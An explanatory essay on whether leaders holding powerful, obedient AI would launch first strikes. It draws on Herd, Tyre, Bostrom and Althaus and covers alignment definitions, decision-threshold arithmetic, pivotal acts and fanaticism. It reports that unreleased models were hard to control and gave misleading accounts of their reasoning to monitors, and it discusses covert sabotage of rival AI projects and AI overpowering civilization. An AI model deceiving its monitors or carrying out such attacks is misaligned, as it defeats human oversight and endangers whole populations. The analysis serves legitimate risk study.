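# Leaders with unusual visions or ideologies in control of powerful AI: the argument that one of them would strike first

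## What is the worry about who commands a powerful AI?

An AI that obeys perfectly is as dangerous as the person it obeys. AI safety research has mostly dealt with a different danger, machines doing things nobody wanted, and much of it aims to make AI systems do what people ask. Some writers on AI risk think a large problem would remain even if this research succeeded, because somebody would still be giving the instructions. If that person held extreme religious beliefs, or a political creed that justified any means, or simply wanted to rule, they could order a very capable AI to attack rival countries, rival AI companies or their own government before anyone else acted. In this argument, the *holder* of an AI is the person or small group whose orders it follows, such as a head of government, a general, the chief executive of an AI company, or a handful of such people acting together.

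### AI that acts

An AI *agent* works toward a goal without a person directing each step, whereas the first popular chatbots answered questions. It plans, writes and runs programs, checks the results and tries again, for hours if need be. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of three hours should finish about half of the tasks that take a human expert three hours, however long the agent itself takes.

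As of December 2026, AI agents can finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could handle tasks that take a person about 3 hours. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, was 12 hours, although METR's error range ran from 5 hours to 66. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Such tests use self-contained tasks with checkable answers, and ordinary work is messier. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half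 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in its own research, agents working alone completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, both at least double the rates in March. The leading companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026), whose *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Staff are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would spare the public some risks but leave very few people in control of the most capable AI in the world.

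### Two meanings of "aligned"

Safety researchers call an AI *aligned* when it has the right aims, but they do not all mean the same aims. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gives the narrow meaning, in which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, later called this property *intent alignment* in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In the 2018 paper, he compared such an AI to a human assistant doing their honest best. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges can still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motive rather than knowledge or skill. Christiano treated getting an AI to try to do the right thing and working out which thing is right as separate problems, and his definition places no restrictions on who H is or what H wants.

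*Value alignment* requires more than intent alignment. A value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own, so it may refuse its holder's orders. Herd (2024), in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, argued that people who call both targets "alignment" end up in partly illusory disputes, because the two differ in difficulty and in what can go wrong.

Suppose a president gives this order: "Our rival's AI project will overtake ours in the spring. Put it out of action, and make sure nobody finds out who did it." An intent-aligned AI might first ask how much harm to bystanders the president will accept, since checking what a holder means is part of trying to do what the holder wants. Then it would carry out the order. A value-aligned AI would weigh the order against the people it would hurt and the war it might start, and would very probably decline, however often the president repeated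 it. Current commercial models fall between the two, because their developers train them both to follow instructions and to observe ethical limits.

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, expects the builders of the first AI systems with general human-level ability (*artificial general intelligence*, or AGI) to choose intent alignment. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) pointed out that this approach spares developers from having to specify human values precisely. People can also order an instruction-following AI to explain its own workings or to shut down, so they can correct mistakes that would be permanent in an AI that acted on its own fixed values. Everyone also prefers their own values to the average of humanity's, and Herd thinks this will influence the people who run AI projects. The drawback of intent alignment, in Herd's words,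 is that it "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge".

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an existential catastrophe is far more likely if an AGI follows its operator's intent than if it is aligned with values a society has chosen democratically. It adds that solving intent alignment before societal alignment could leave the world worse off than solving neither. This second claim is open to doubt, since an AI that follows nobody's intent could be worse than one that follows a bad person's. Value alignment is also difficult because people disagree about which values are right, and if developers give a very powerful AI the wrong ones and it will not accept correction, nobody can undo the error.

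### What a first strike would be

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor with no human help, and notes that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how the loop starts before that point. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner. Each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

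If the loop ran fast enough, the project that entered it first might gain a growing lead over everyone else. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together. This is a demanding standard, because the strongest country in the world could still fall short if the others could combine against it or could destroy its cities with missiles even while losing.

Safety writers use *pivotal act* for a single forceful action meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, such as sabotaging every rival project and then watching for new ones. The term usually implies good intentions. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) objected that a successful pivotal act and a successful first attack were the same thing. Herd agreed that they require the same capabilities but reserved the term for the benevolent version. The rivals targeted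 would have trouble telling which version they faced.

A *first strike* is an attack on rival AI projects, rival states or the attacker's own government, launched before the target has attacked. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, but here it covers quiet campaigns of sabotage as well as open war. It also covers an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group seizes power using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. A *preventive* attack forestalls a threat the attacker expects later, while a *pre-emptive* attack forestalls one the attacker believes is imminent. The president's order above is preventive because nothing will happen before spring, and even then the rival may only take the lead. The same order would be pre-emptive if the president had learned that the rival would attack within hours.

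Both definitions depend on what the attacker believes, which is one reason a leader's view of the world matters so much to this argument. A leader whose creed treats outsiders as permanent enemies can find a reason for preventive attack at almost any time. A holder of powerful AI might also strike first with no threat to forestall, either for conquest or to bring about a future that a prophecy or a theory of history requires.

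### Two neighboring dangers

In public debate this worry is often confused with two others. One is *misaligned AI*, which acts against everyone's orders, including its holder's. Christiano's stock example on AXRP was a system whose goal is to make paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system would harm its holder along with everyone else. The worry about holders concerns an AI that does as it is told, so the usual remedy for misalignment, better methods of making AI do what its operators want, does not address it. Those methods may even make things worse by giving a reckless holder a more reliable tool.

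However, we can't yet assume that a powerful AI would obey its commander. The people who spoke to Mills said that the strongest internal models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some had produced misleading accounts of their own reasoning to satisfy human monitors. If a leader gave such a model a military order, it might do something quite different.

Another related worry is terrorism. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI for help with a biological weapon. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s and tried several times to kill with chemical and biological agents. Dozens died. According to one historian, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Aum's leaders had the intent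 and many trained scientists, but they still mostly failed. Nielsen fears that AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked.

A cult like that has to get past safeguards that someone else built into the AI, or obtain a model without them, and then find materials and equipment. Refusals by the AI, controls on laboratory supplies and ordinary police work all make this harder. The holder of a leading AI system, however, may be the one who decides what the safeguards are, and a holder who is also a head of government commands the police. There are far fewer holders than potential terrorists, which should make them easier to watch, but hardly anyone has the authority to watch them.

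Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, would resist sorting the dangers in this way. He thinks the root problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever ends up wielding it, and he objects when listeners take his concern to be "misuse" as opposed to runaway machines. His account of where the danger comes from is hard to fault, but the sorting still matters for choosing remedies, since a measure that stops a cult may not stop a president.

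### How the idea developed

The idea that the first project to build a very capable AI might gain everything predates the technology. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, setting off what he called an intelligence explosion. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading project would get so far ahead that it could dictate the future to everyone else. He also considered who might run that project. Most of the debate that followed, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky were prominent, concerned whether the machine would escape its makers, and what its operators wanted was a side issue. Christiano, for example, recalls first working on "the AI control problem", Bostrom's name for the difficulty of coping with an AI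 whose preferences differ from its operator's.

Between 2024 and 2026, more attention turned to the people who would command a powerful AI. Language models had proved fairly good at understanding what people meant, and an AI that followed orders began to look like something companies would really build. Herd started from that premise in posts from 2024 and asked what would happen once several people commanded such systems. One answer was that the most ruthless of them would attack first. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) was less confident than before that obedience would be easy to achieve and more confident that developers would aim for it, and called it the main target of current work in practice.

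Nielsen's April 2025 talk reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that alignment research reduces some risks but also makes superintelligence easier to sell, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner. In response to the objection that few people want to destroy the world and that the authorities can monitor those who do, he says that a great many people want power over others. He gives the example of colonial empires, which crushed indigenous peoples out of indifference as often as malice. In a footnote to some skeptics' assurances, he asks whose control people mean when they speak of "our" control of AI. His main concern, though, is cheap, destructive technology available to many people, so his talk only partly supports the narrower case about one leader with a commanding lead.

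By late 2026 the language had grown more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano on a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI systems produced by a loop of self-improvement to be able to overpower human civilization in a conflict. In these statements, neither specifies whose orders the AI would be following, if anyone's. The magazine adds that this timeline is an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, and that many of their premises are still strongly disputed.

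### What the argument assumes

The argument that a leader with extreme aims would strike first and win rests on five assumptions. The last two concern whether the attack would succeed. A leader who wrongly believed them might still attack, and the war could kill millions even if the leader lost.

- Some holder will want something badly enough, or believe something firmly enough, to think that attacking first is worth it.
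- That holder can give the order and see it take effect before ministers, officers, colleagues or courts can step in.
- The AI will carry out the order, without refusing and without pursuing aims of its own.
- Self-improvement will run fast enough to give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage before rivals notice and catch up.
- Nuclear-armed rivals will lack a *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive the attack and retaliate, or the holder will accept the retaliation.

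## How does the argument for a first strike run?

Seth Herd combined these assumptions into a single argument in his August 2024 post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He asked readers to convince him he was wrong, and after a long discussion he changed part of his conclusion. The original argument has five premises.

1. The first AI systems with general human-level ability will follow orders, not least because the people who run AI projects like power.
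2. Nobody will stop the technology from spreading in time. If AI improves gradually, the first holder will have no wonder weapon. They would have to break into rival projects' software and then keep watch for new projects, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. They may not have the nerve to try.
3. More and more holders will therefore gain AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Herd later explained that he meant improvement with no humans involved at all, which would have to wait for robots roughly as capable as people. He expected those within ten years.
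4. The first holder to attack will probably win, by telling their AI to hide, improve itself and prepare until it has a plan that works.
5. The least scrupulous holder will move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

Herd thought the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia. The second premise looks weak, since Herd himself says in the same post that it is naive to expect governments not to grab world-changing power while they can.

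Herd compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. In his version the players meet only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. One reader objected that real countries and companies deal with each other repeatedly, which is a large part of why they benefit from cooperating. Herd conceded that the fit was imperfect but still thought it frighteningly close, because whoever betrayed the others first could be reasonably sure of surviving and prospering, with no rival left to take revenge.

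### When attacking looks better than waiting

Herd gave no formula, but the choice he describes is a bet. If a leader who strikes has a probability p of winning, striking looks worthwhile when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing) > value of waiting.

If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, the left-hand side is 100 × p. A leader who values a world shared with rivals at 80 will strike only if p exceeds 0.8. A leader who values the same world at 10, perhaps because people of what the leader considers the wrong faith would still rule half of it, will strike if p exceeds 0.1. Even if both had the same AI and the same intelligence reports, at even odds the first would wait and the second would attack. These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much any leader values a shared world.

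Scruples also change how much a leader values winning. Suppose the first leader would rate a victory that killed millions at only 60. An attack could then never be justified, however likely it was to succeed, because even certain victory would be worth less than the 80 the leader would get by waiting. A leader who doesn't count those deaths would still rate victory at 100. Herd made the same point in a reply to a reader, saying that building "a superbrain and a robot army" in secret is not the first order a good person would give.

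The prospect of retaliation raises the threshold. If a failed attack led to a nuclear war that both leaders rated at −100, the first leader's threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.1 to 0.55. The threat most affects the leader who cares least about a shared world, provided that leader minds being destroyed.

Fear of being attacked lowers the threshold further. Suppose the first leader comes to believe there is a 50% chance that a rival will attack, and that such an attack would succeed. Waiting is now worth half of 80, so the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A leader who wants peace can then have reason to start a war, and the rival may be making the same calculation. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* suggests that this fear would arise because people will probably recognize the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, which gives states an incentive to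 act before they are sure it has arrived.

The drop to 0.4 assumes that the rival's attack could not fail. If it were as likely to fail as the leader's own, and repelling it won the whole prize, the threshold would be 0.6. Two leaders who both value peace at 80 and give any attacker a 60% chance of success therefore have no reason to fight unless one of them thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. Their situation is less dangerous than Herd's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking even a rival it trusts completely, because they could avoid a war by reassuring each other. Herd's version fits only if the attacker is nearly certain to win or at least one leader cares little for peace.

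### Why the number of holders matters

If each of n holders has an independent chance r of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one of them attacks within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^(n × t). With r at 1%, five holders give a risk of about 5% a year and 40% over ten years. With a hundred holders, each no more likely to attack than the original five, the risk is 63% in the first year.

Treating all holders alike is unrealistic, and Herd's fifth premise depends on differences between them. Suppose instead that 2% of potential holders are prone to strike, that each of these has a 20% chance of attacking each year, and that the rest never attack. The risk of at least one attack over ten years is then about 9% with five holders and 59% with fifty.

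The two models lead to different advice. If every holder carries a 1% risk, the danger grows every year, and choosing the holders carefully makes no difference. In the mixed model, most of the danger depends on who the holders are. A group of five has a 90% chance of including nobody who is prone to strike, compared with 36% for a group of fifty, and a group without such a person is safe for as long as its members stay in charge. But presidents lose elections and chief executives retire, and each successor is as likely to be prone to strike as the original holders were, so even a small group would not stay safe forever.

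Both models also assume that holders act independently, but they would influence each other. One holder's preparations would alarm the others and make them more likely to attack too, while a holder who saw the others join forces against aggressors might be deterred. The formula is much more useful for showing how quickly small risks add up than for predicting when an attack would come.

### Good intentions and bad estimates

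Even a well-meaning leader might strike first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, but any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Members disagree about whether the step is wise. It happens if even one of them decides to take it, and the member who thinks best of it has probably overestimated its value. The three philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize.

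In one model, each of N people estimates the value of an initiative as its true value, V, plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose the initiative is harmful, with V equal to −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would then go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

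The same calculation applies to a first strike. Suppose four leaders all value a shared world at 80, and an attack's true probability of success is 60%, so by their own standards none of them should attack. If their estimates of that probability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will estimate it at above 80% and order an attack.

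Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that comes close. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to act. A leader who controlled a powerful AI would face a similar problem in guessing how far a secretive rival had got, and would have less time to discover a mistake.

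People who know about the curse can counter it by assuming that their own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and requiring a wider margin before they act. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on this basis that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility, rather than everyone who can act alone. A group can also vote, or leave the decision to existing laws and institutions. But rival AI projects keep secrets from each other, and it would be hard for them to vote on a surprise attack. These remedies also work only among people who are trying to serve the common good, so they would not restrain the holder Herd fears most.

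The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a plan. If a worldwide halt to AI development needed every holder's consent, the holder with the lowest opinion of it would decide whether it happened.

Some critics think the unilateralist's curse does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favor their advice against acting alone, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right to defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. This is a fair reason to doubt any general rule against acting alone, but it carries less weight when the act is an attack on other countries, which nobody could undo if it turned out to be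 a mistake.

### What readers objected

The reader who equated a pivotal act with a successful first attack thought this made Herd's premises contradict each other, since no attacker could win for good if a pivotal act was too difficult. Herd replied that an act can be possible and still be bloody and dangerous, so a decent holder might put it off until it became bloodier still, while the worst holder might go ahead. This removes the contradiction, but the argument now depends only on a difference in what holders are willing to do. Herd offers little evidence for that difference beyond a plausible view of human nature.

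Another reader did not believe that society would stand by. Gradual progress would bring mass unemployment, floods of machine-made propaganda and a transformed economy long before anyone could order an AI to conquer the world. These changes would shift public opinion and governments' sense of what they could and must do. Herd answered that his argument holds even if people are paying attention, because it requires only that they make poor decisions, "which people do constantly". That is true, but a frightened public could still force governments to limit the number of holders, which would help a great deal, judging by the arithmetic above.

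Herd compared the situation to nuclear weapons. Nine states have them and have so far avoided destroying one another, which he found only mildly encouraging because nine is a small number. A reader was more hopeful, arguing that every additional nuclear power adds to the forces an aggressor must reckon with, and that the states that want to survive will always outnumber the one that wants to destroy them. Herd accepted that deterrence might grow stronger with more participants. He said that restoring the threat of mutual destruction could be a workable strategy for AI, and that he had not considered it before.

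The nuclear record is also a check on the arithmetic. At least five countries have had nuclear weapons since China's first test in 1964. If each had run a 1% risk a year of launching a nuclear attack, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 4%. The true risk has presumably been well below 1%, although Herd points to at least two occasions when someone refused to follow instructions that called for a launch. He doubts that the record will carry over to AI. Nuclear powers hold back because they expect to be destroyed in return, whereas AI might let an attacker win without being destroyed, and might spread far more widely than nuclear weapons have. Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power is a separate and difficult question.

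Other readers objected that defenders would have AI too and could build up their strength just as fast, or that each leader's own AI would warn against a disastrous attack. Herd replied that the ruthless would start building up earlier, and that he wasn't sure the AI would find a better plan to recommend. One reader doubted that people would stay in charge long enough to fight such a war, because as AI takes over more of the economy, they might hand over one decision after another until most of the important players are AI systems. Herd agreed that this was plausible. If it happened quickly, a human leader would have only a short time in which to order a first strike.

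### Tyre's conditions

Herd's post refers readers to a more systematic treatment by Eli Tyre, *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. Tyre was mainly concerned with AI that turns against people, but the analysis applies equally to AI under orders. It sets out when somebody would need to stop rival projects by force before they produced a dangerous AI. The conditions concern the weapon or method on which a war between powerful AI systems would turn:

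- It favors attack over defense, or it favors the more intelligent side over the side with more equipment.
- It is also cheap to develop and use, or possible to develop and use quietly.

To explain the advantage of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AI systems commanding fleets of drones, one 50% smarter than the other, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to make the fight even. If it would need only a few, numbers matter more than intelligence, and humanity's head start in factories and armies would protect it for a while. If no realistic number would be enough, even a slightly smarter opponent is a mortal threat.

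Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, since almost nothing can stop them once they are in the air. They fail the second because they require scarce uranium and a large, complicated program, which is why other countries have been able to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If people could have made nuclear explosions with household materials, Tyre thinks there would have been very little hope of controlling them.

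Tyre expects powerful AI to meet both conditions, because an attacker can choose any method and needs only one weak point, while a defender has to be ready for every method. Even if defense were stronger when the first such AI appeared, the next generation might invent something within months that gave attackers the advantage. One reader objected that Russia also had its choice of methods against Ukraine and still failed to overrun it. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, and Germany still lost. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that most aggressors want to take over a country rather than annihilate it, which limits the weapons they can use. By that reasoning, a leader who wants people to rule should be easier to resist than one who would be content for everyone else to die.

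Tyre thinks that if the conditions do not hold, many roughly equal AI systems could protect one another, as long as the best isn't far ahead and they don't collude. All of this concerns p, the attacker's chance of winning, and leaves open whether any holder would want to attack.

### Should the first holder act before the others?

Two days after publishing the post, Herd edited it to say that the danger was so obvious that the first group to control such an AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at considerable risk. He thought a few AI systems under different governments might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely. He hoped a government would call for a worldwide halt to AI development, promise to share the benefits of its own AI, and use that AI to find and sabotage projects abroad. The sabotage would also be a first strike, because its targets would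 not have attacked anyone.

In the original version, the danger comes from the worst of many holders, so it grows with their number. After the edit, the first holder moves before there are many others, and the outcome depends mostly on who that holder is and how nuclear-armed rivals respond to the sabotage. Another participant doubted this would happen, because sabotage on that scale is illegal, AI companies generally obey the law, and there was no sign that any of them was planning it. The participant thought governments were more likely to act, but that they might underestimate a rival's progress or be unwilling to start a war. The participant also thought it unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that the United States would block every rival project in time.

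*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) had already objected that merely holding such plans does harm. People change jobs and talk, so other companies will learn that a competitor means to destroy their hardware someday. They will then fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. In terms of the formula, a plan for a benign strike raises everyone else's fear of attack and so lowers their thresholds. The post accepts that someone should be able to shut down an AI that has escaped control, or a reckless country's project, but argues that the companies building AI should not have that ability. A company with alarming new capabilities could instead show them to influential outsiders, who would then have reason to support regulation.

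One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favor pivotal acts mostly do so because they doubt that governments or the United Nations will act in time, and showing that unilateral force is dangerous doesn't remove that doubt. Another commenter questioned whether force was needed at all, since a safe AI with a lead could help defend people, deter attackers and broker agreements, and its lead might grow peacefully through trade and research.

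This dispute stems from a disagreement about how bad it would be for one holder to win. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that most people might end up all right even under a dictatorial government with a monopoly on superintelligence, because the AI could produce great abundance. Herd has moved somewhat toward this view. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he is "guardedly optimistic" about one or a few people commanding an obedient superintelligence. This is because he thinks people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. One objection in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* is that most such rulers would never think to ask their AI to help them become better.

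Herd's own earlier argument is another objection to his optimism about people in general. If the least scrupulous holder of powerful AI moves first and wins, the ruler will not be a typical person. In a summary of his research, Herd still lists selfish humans seizing control among the problems with AI that follows instructions, and he puts humanity's chances of long-term survival at around 50%.

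## Which goals and beliefs would make a leader more likely to strike first?

A leader's aims affect the bet described above by changing the values of winning, losing and waiting. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack looks worthwhile:

(value of waiting − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of losing).

Ambition, political ideology, religious belief, cruelty and even kindness can all lower this threshold, though they affect different parts of it. Real leaders usually have several of these motives at once.

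### Five motives

A leader who simply wants to rule values winning highly but usually has a lot to lose. Presidents and chief executives already live well, and they can't rule if they die in a failed attack. If such a leader rates victory at 100, their current position at 60 and destruction at −100, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. The danger is greater when the leader is about to lose power. If waiting means prison, which the leader rates at −50, the threshold falls to 25%.

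Political ideology mostly makes waiting less attractive. A leader who blames a rival nation or class for the world's misery will not be content to share the world with it. Belief in a law of history may persuade a leader that an attack can't fail, but it can also make the leader more patient, because victory seems certain in the end. Most leaders with a political ideology also want a society left to govern, so the threat of nuclear destruction should still deter them.

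Religious belief can change how a leader values defeat. A leader who expects paradise for dying in a holy war might rate defeat at 50 rather than −100. If the same leader rates a godless present at 10, the formula gives a negative number, so an attack would look worthwhile even if it were certain to fail. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) cites interviews with failed suicide bombers, many of whom seem to have believed literally in heaven and hell, and argues that such beliefs make deterrence impossible. That may be true of people who have volunteered to die, but it is less clear for the leaders who send them, since those leaders seldom volunteer themselves.

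Belief in the end times also affects when a leader would strike, because a believer may feel a duty to bring about a war that a prophecy foretells. The jihadist group ISIS wasted resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. But many believers think only God may set the date or judge the wicked, which gives them a reason to wait.

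*Malevolent traits* are markedly high narcissism (grandiosity and a craving for admiration), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), Machiavellianism (manipulation of others) or sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). They mainly affect how much a leader values winning. A leader without empathy would not value it less because of the harm to others, and a sadist might even count the victims' suffering as a gain. But these traits do not make people indifferent to their own destruction.

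A benevolent leader may strike because delay seems unbearable. About 60 million people die every year, and a leader who expected AI to cure most diseases might blame many of those deaths on rivals who get in the way. A leader convinced that a rival's careless AI will kill everyone has even less reason to wait. If waiting is as bad as losing, any chance of winning justifies a strike. Kind people have scruples about war, but a sufficiently wonderful imagined future can outweigh any number of victims in their minds. Althaus and colleagues admire effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but concede that it might itself become fanatical. Well-meaning leaders are also the most exposed to the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever most overestimates the benefits of acting goes ahead alone.

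### What makes a believer a fanatic

Any of these motives is more dangerous in someone who can't imagine being wrong. Althaus and colleagues define *ideological fanatics* as people who are absolutely certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means, including mass violence. The essay uses "fanaticism" rather than "extremism", which usually describes movements on the edge of society, because fanatics can also run a state.

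Three traits would make a leader more likely to strike first. Certainty makes a leader overestimate the chance of success, hatred makes them place less value on a world that still contains the enemy, and a readiness to use any means removes their scruples about the harm done in winning.

Much of the danger disappears if certainty, hatred or willingness to use violence is missing. The essay describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds hateful beliefs but treats them as probabilities, so evidence might still change his mind. A person without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and a person who rejects violence may hold vile opinions for a lifetime without acting on them. Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

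A leader's official creed is weak evidence of fanaticism, because many members of ideological movements are opportunists. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members, but Althaus and colleagues think most are careerists. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis in which 40% of members believed in feng shui, a belief that is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

### Why fanatics find it harder to avoid war

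War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle they should prefer a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. They have equal chances of winning it in a war, and the fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gave each more than 30. Althaus and colleagues list five reasons why such deals fail, drawn mainly from James Fearon and Christopher Blattman, who study the causes of war. They argue that fanaticism worsens four of them.

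Overconfidence would make a leader more likely to strike first. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war over it. If each expects to gain 60 from fighting, after the costs of war, no division can satisfy both. In 2014 ISIS set out to create a caliphate across Iraq and Syria with perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion. Its opponents had the support of the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military. People who believe that God or history is on their side are especially prone to overconfidence.

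A deal is also impossible if either side regards every concession as a betrayal. Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. Someone who believes that God granted them the whole site has no use for half of it, and leaders who bargain over sacred land may be killed for it. Religious extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 and Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for compromising with the other side. But people can abandon even sacred values. Imperial Japan's government treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, yet it surrendered after the second atomic bomb.

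War is also more likely when the people who choose it do not suffer from it. Fanatics who gain power almost always set up an autocracy, and a dictator in a bunker can ignore the 20 that the country would lose by fighting. A population that wants peace may restrain even a dictator, but fanaticism can remove this restraint by making ordinary people want war too. Many Japanese soldiers in the Second World War considered death for the Emperor the highest honor.

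Secrecy is the cause of conflict that fanaticism does not clearly worsen. Whatever they believe, rivals have reasons to hide their strengths and bluff about their resolve. For example, if an AI company conceals a breakthrough, its competitors must guess how much time they have, and a wrong guess could start a conflict that accurate information would have prevented. The essay speculates only that fanatics might make bluffing more dangerous because they tolerate more risk.

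Deals may also fail because nobody can enforce them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Fanatics make this problem worse because their promises are less believable than their threats. They may well carry out a threat to kill someone they consider evil, but they have little reason to keep a promise to help that person. Hitler, for example, broke his non-aggression pact with Stalin by invading the Soviet Union in 1941.

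This commitment problem matters most for a first strike with AI. A state that expects a rival to overtake it can't rely on the rival's promise to behave well afterwards, especially if the rival's leader is a fanatic. A moderate leader could therefore launch a preventive attack on a fanatic who is close to building a very powerful AI.

The case for these mechanisms rests mostly on historical examples, some of them mixed. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, so fanatics can make deals when it suits them. Althaus and colleagues also cite robust evidence that democracies seldom fight one another, which is relevant because fanatics in power are hardly ever democrats. But they accept that the evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is weak.

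### A survey on eternal punishment

Fanatics might also value victory for what it would let them do to their enemies. To find out how many people would want extreme revenge, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a valid age. They also asked what share of humanity deserves a very happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and removed people whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

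In the main question, respondents rated how much they agreed that, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted respondents as consistent only if they agreed, answered "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. By that standard, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan endorsed eternal extreme punishment, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

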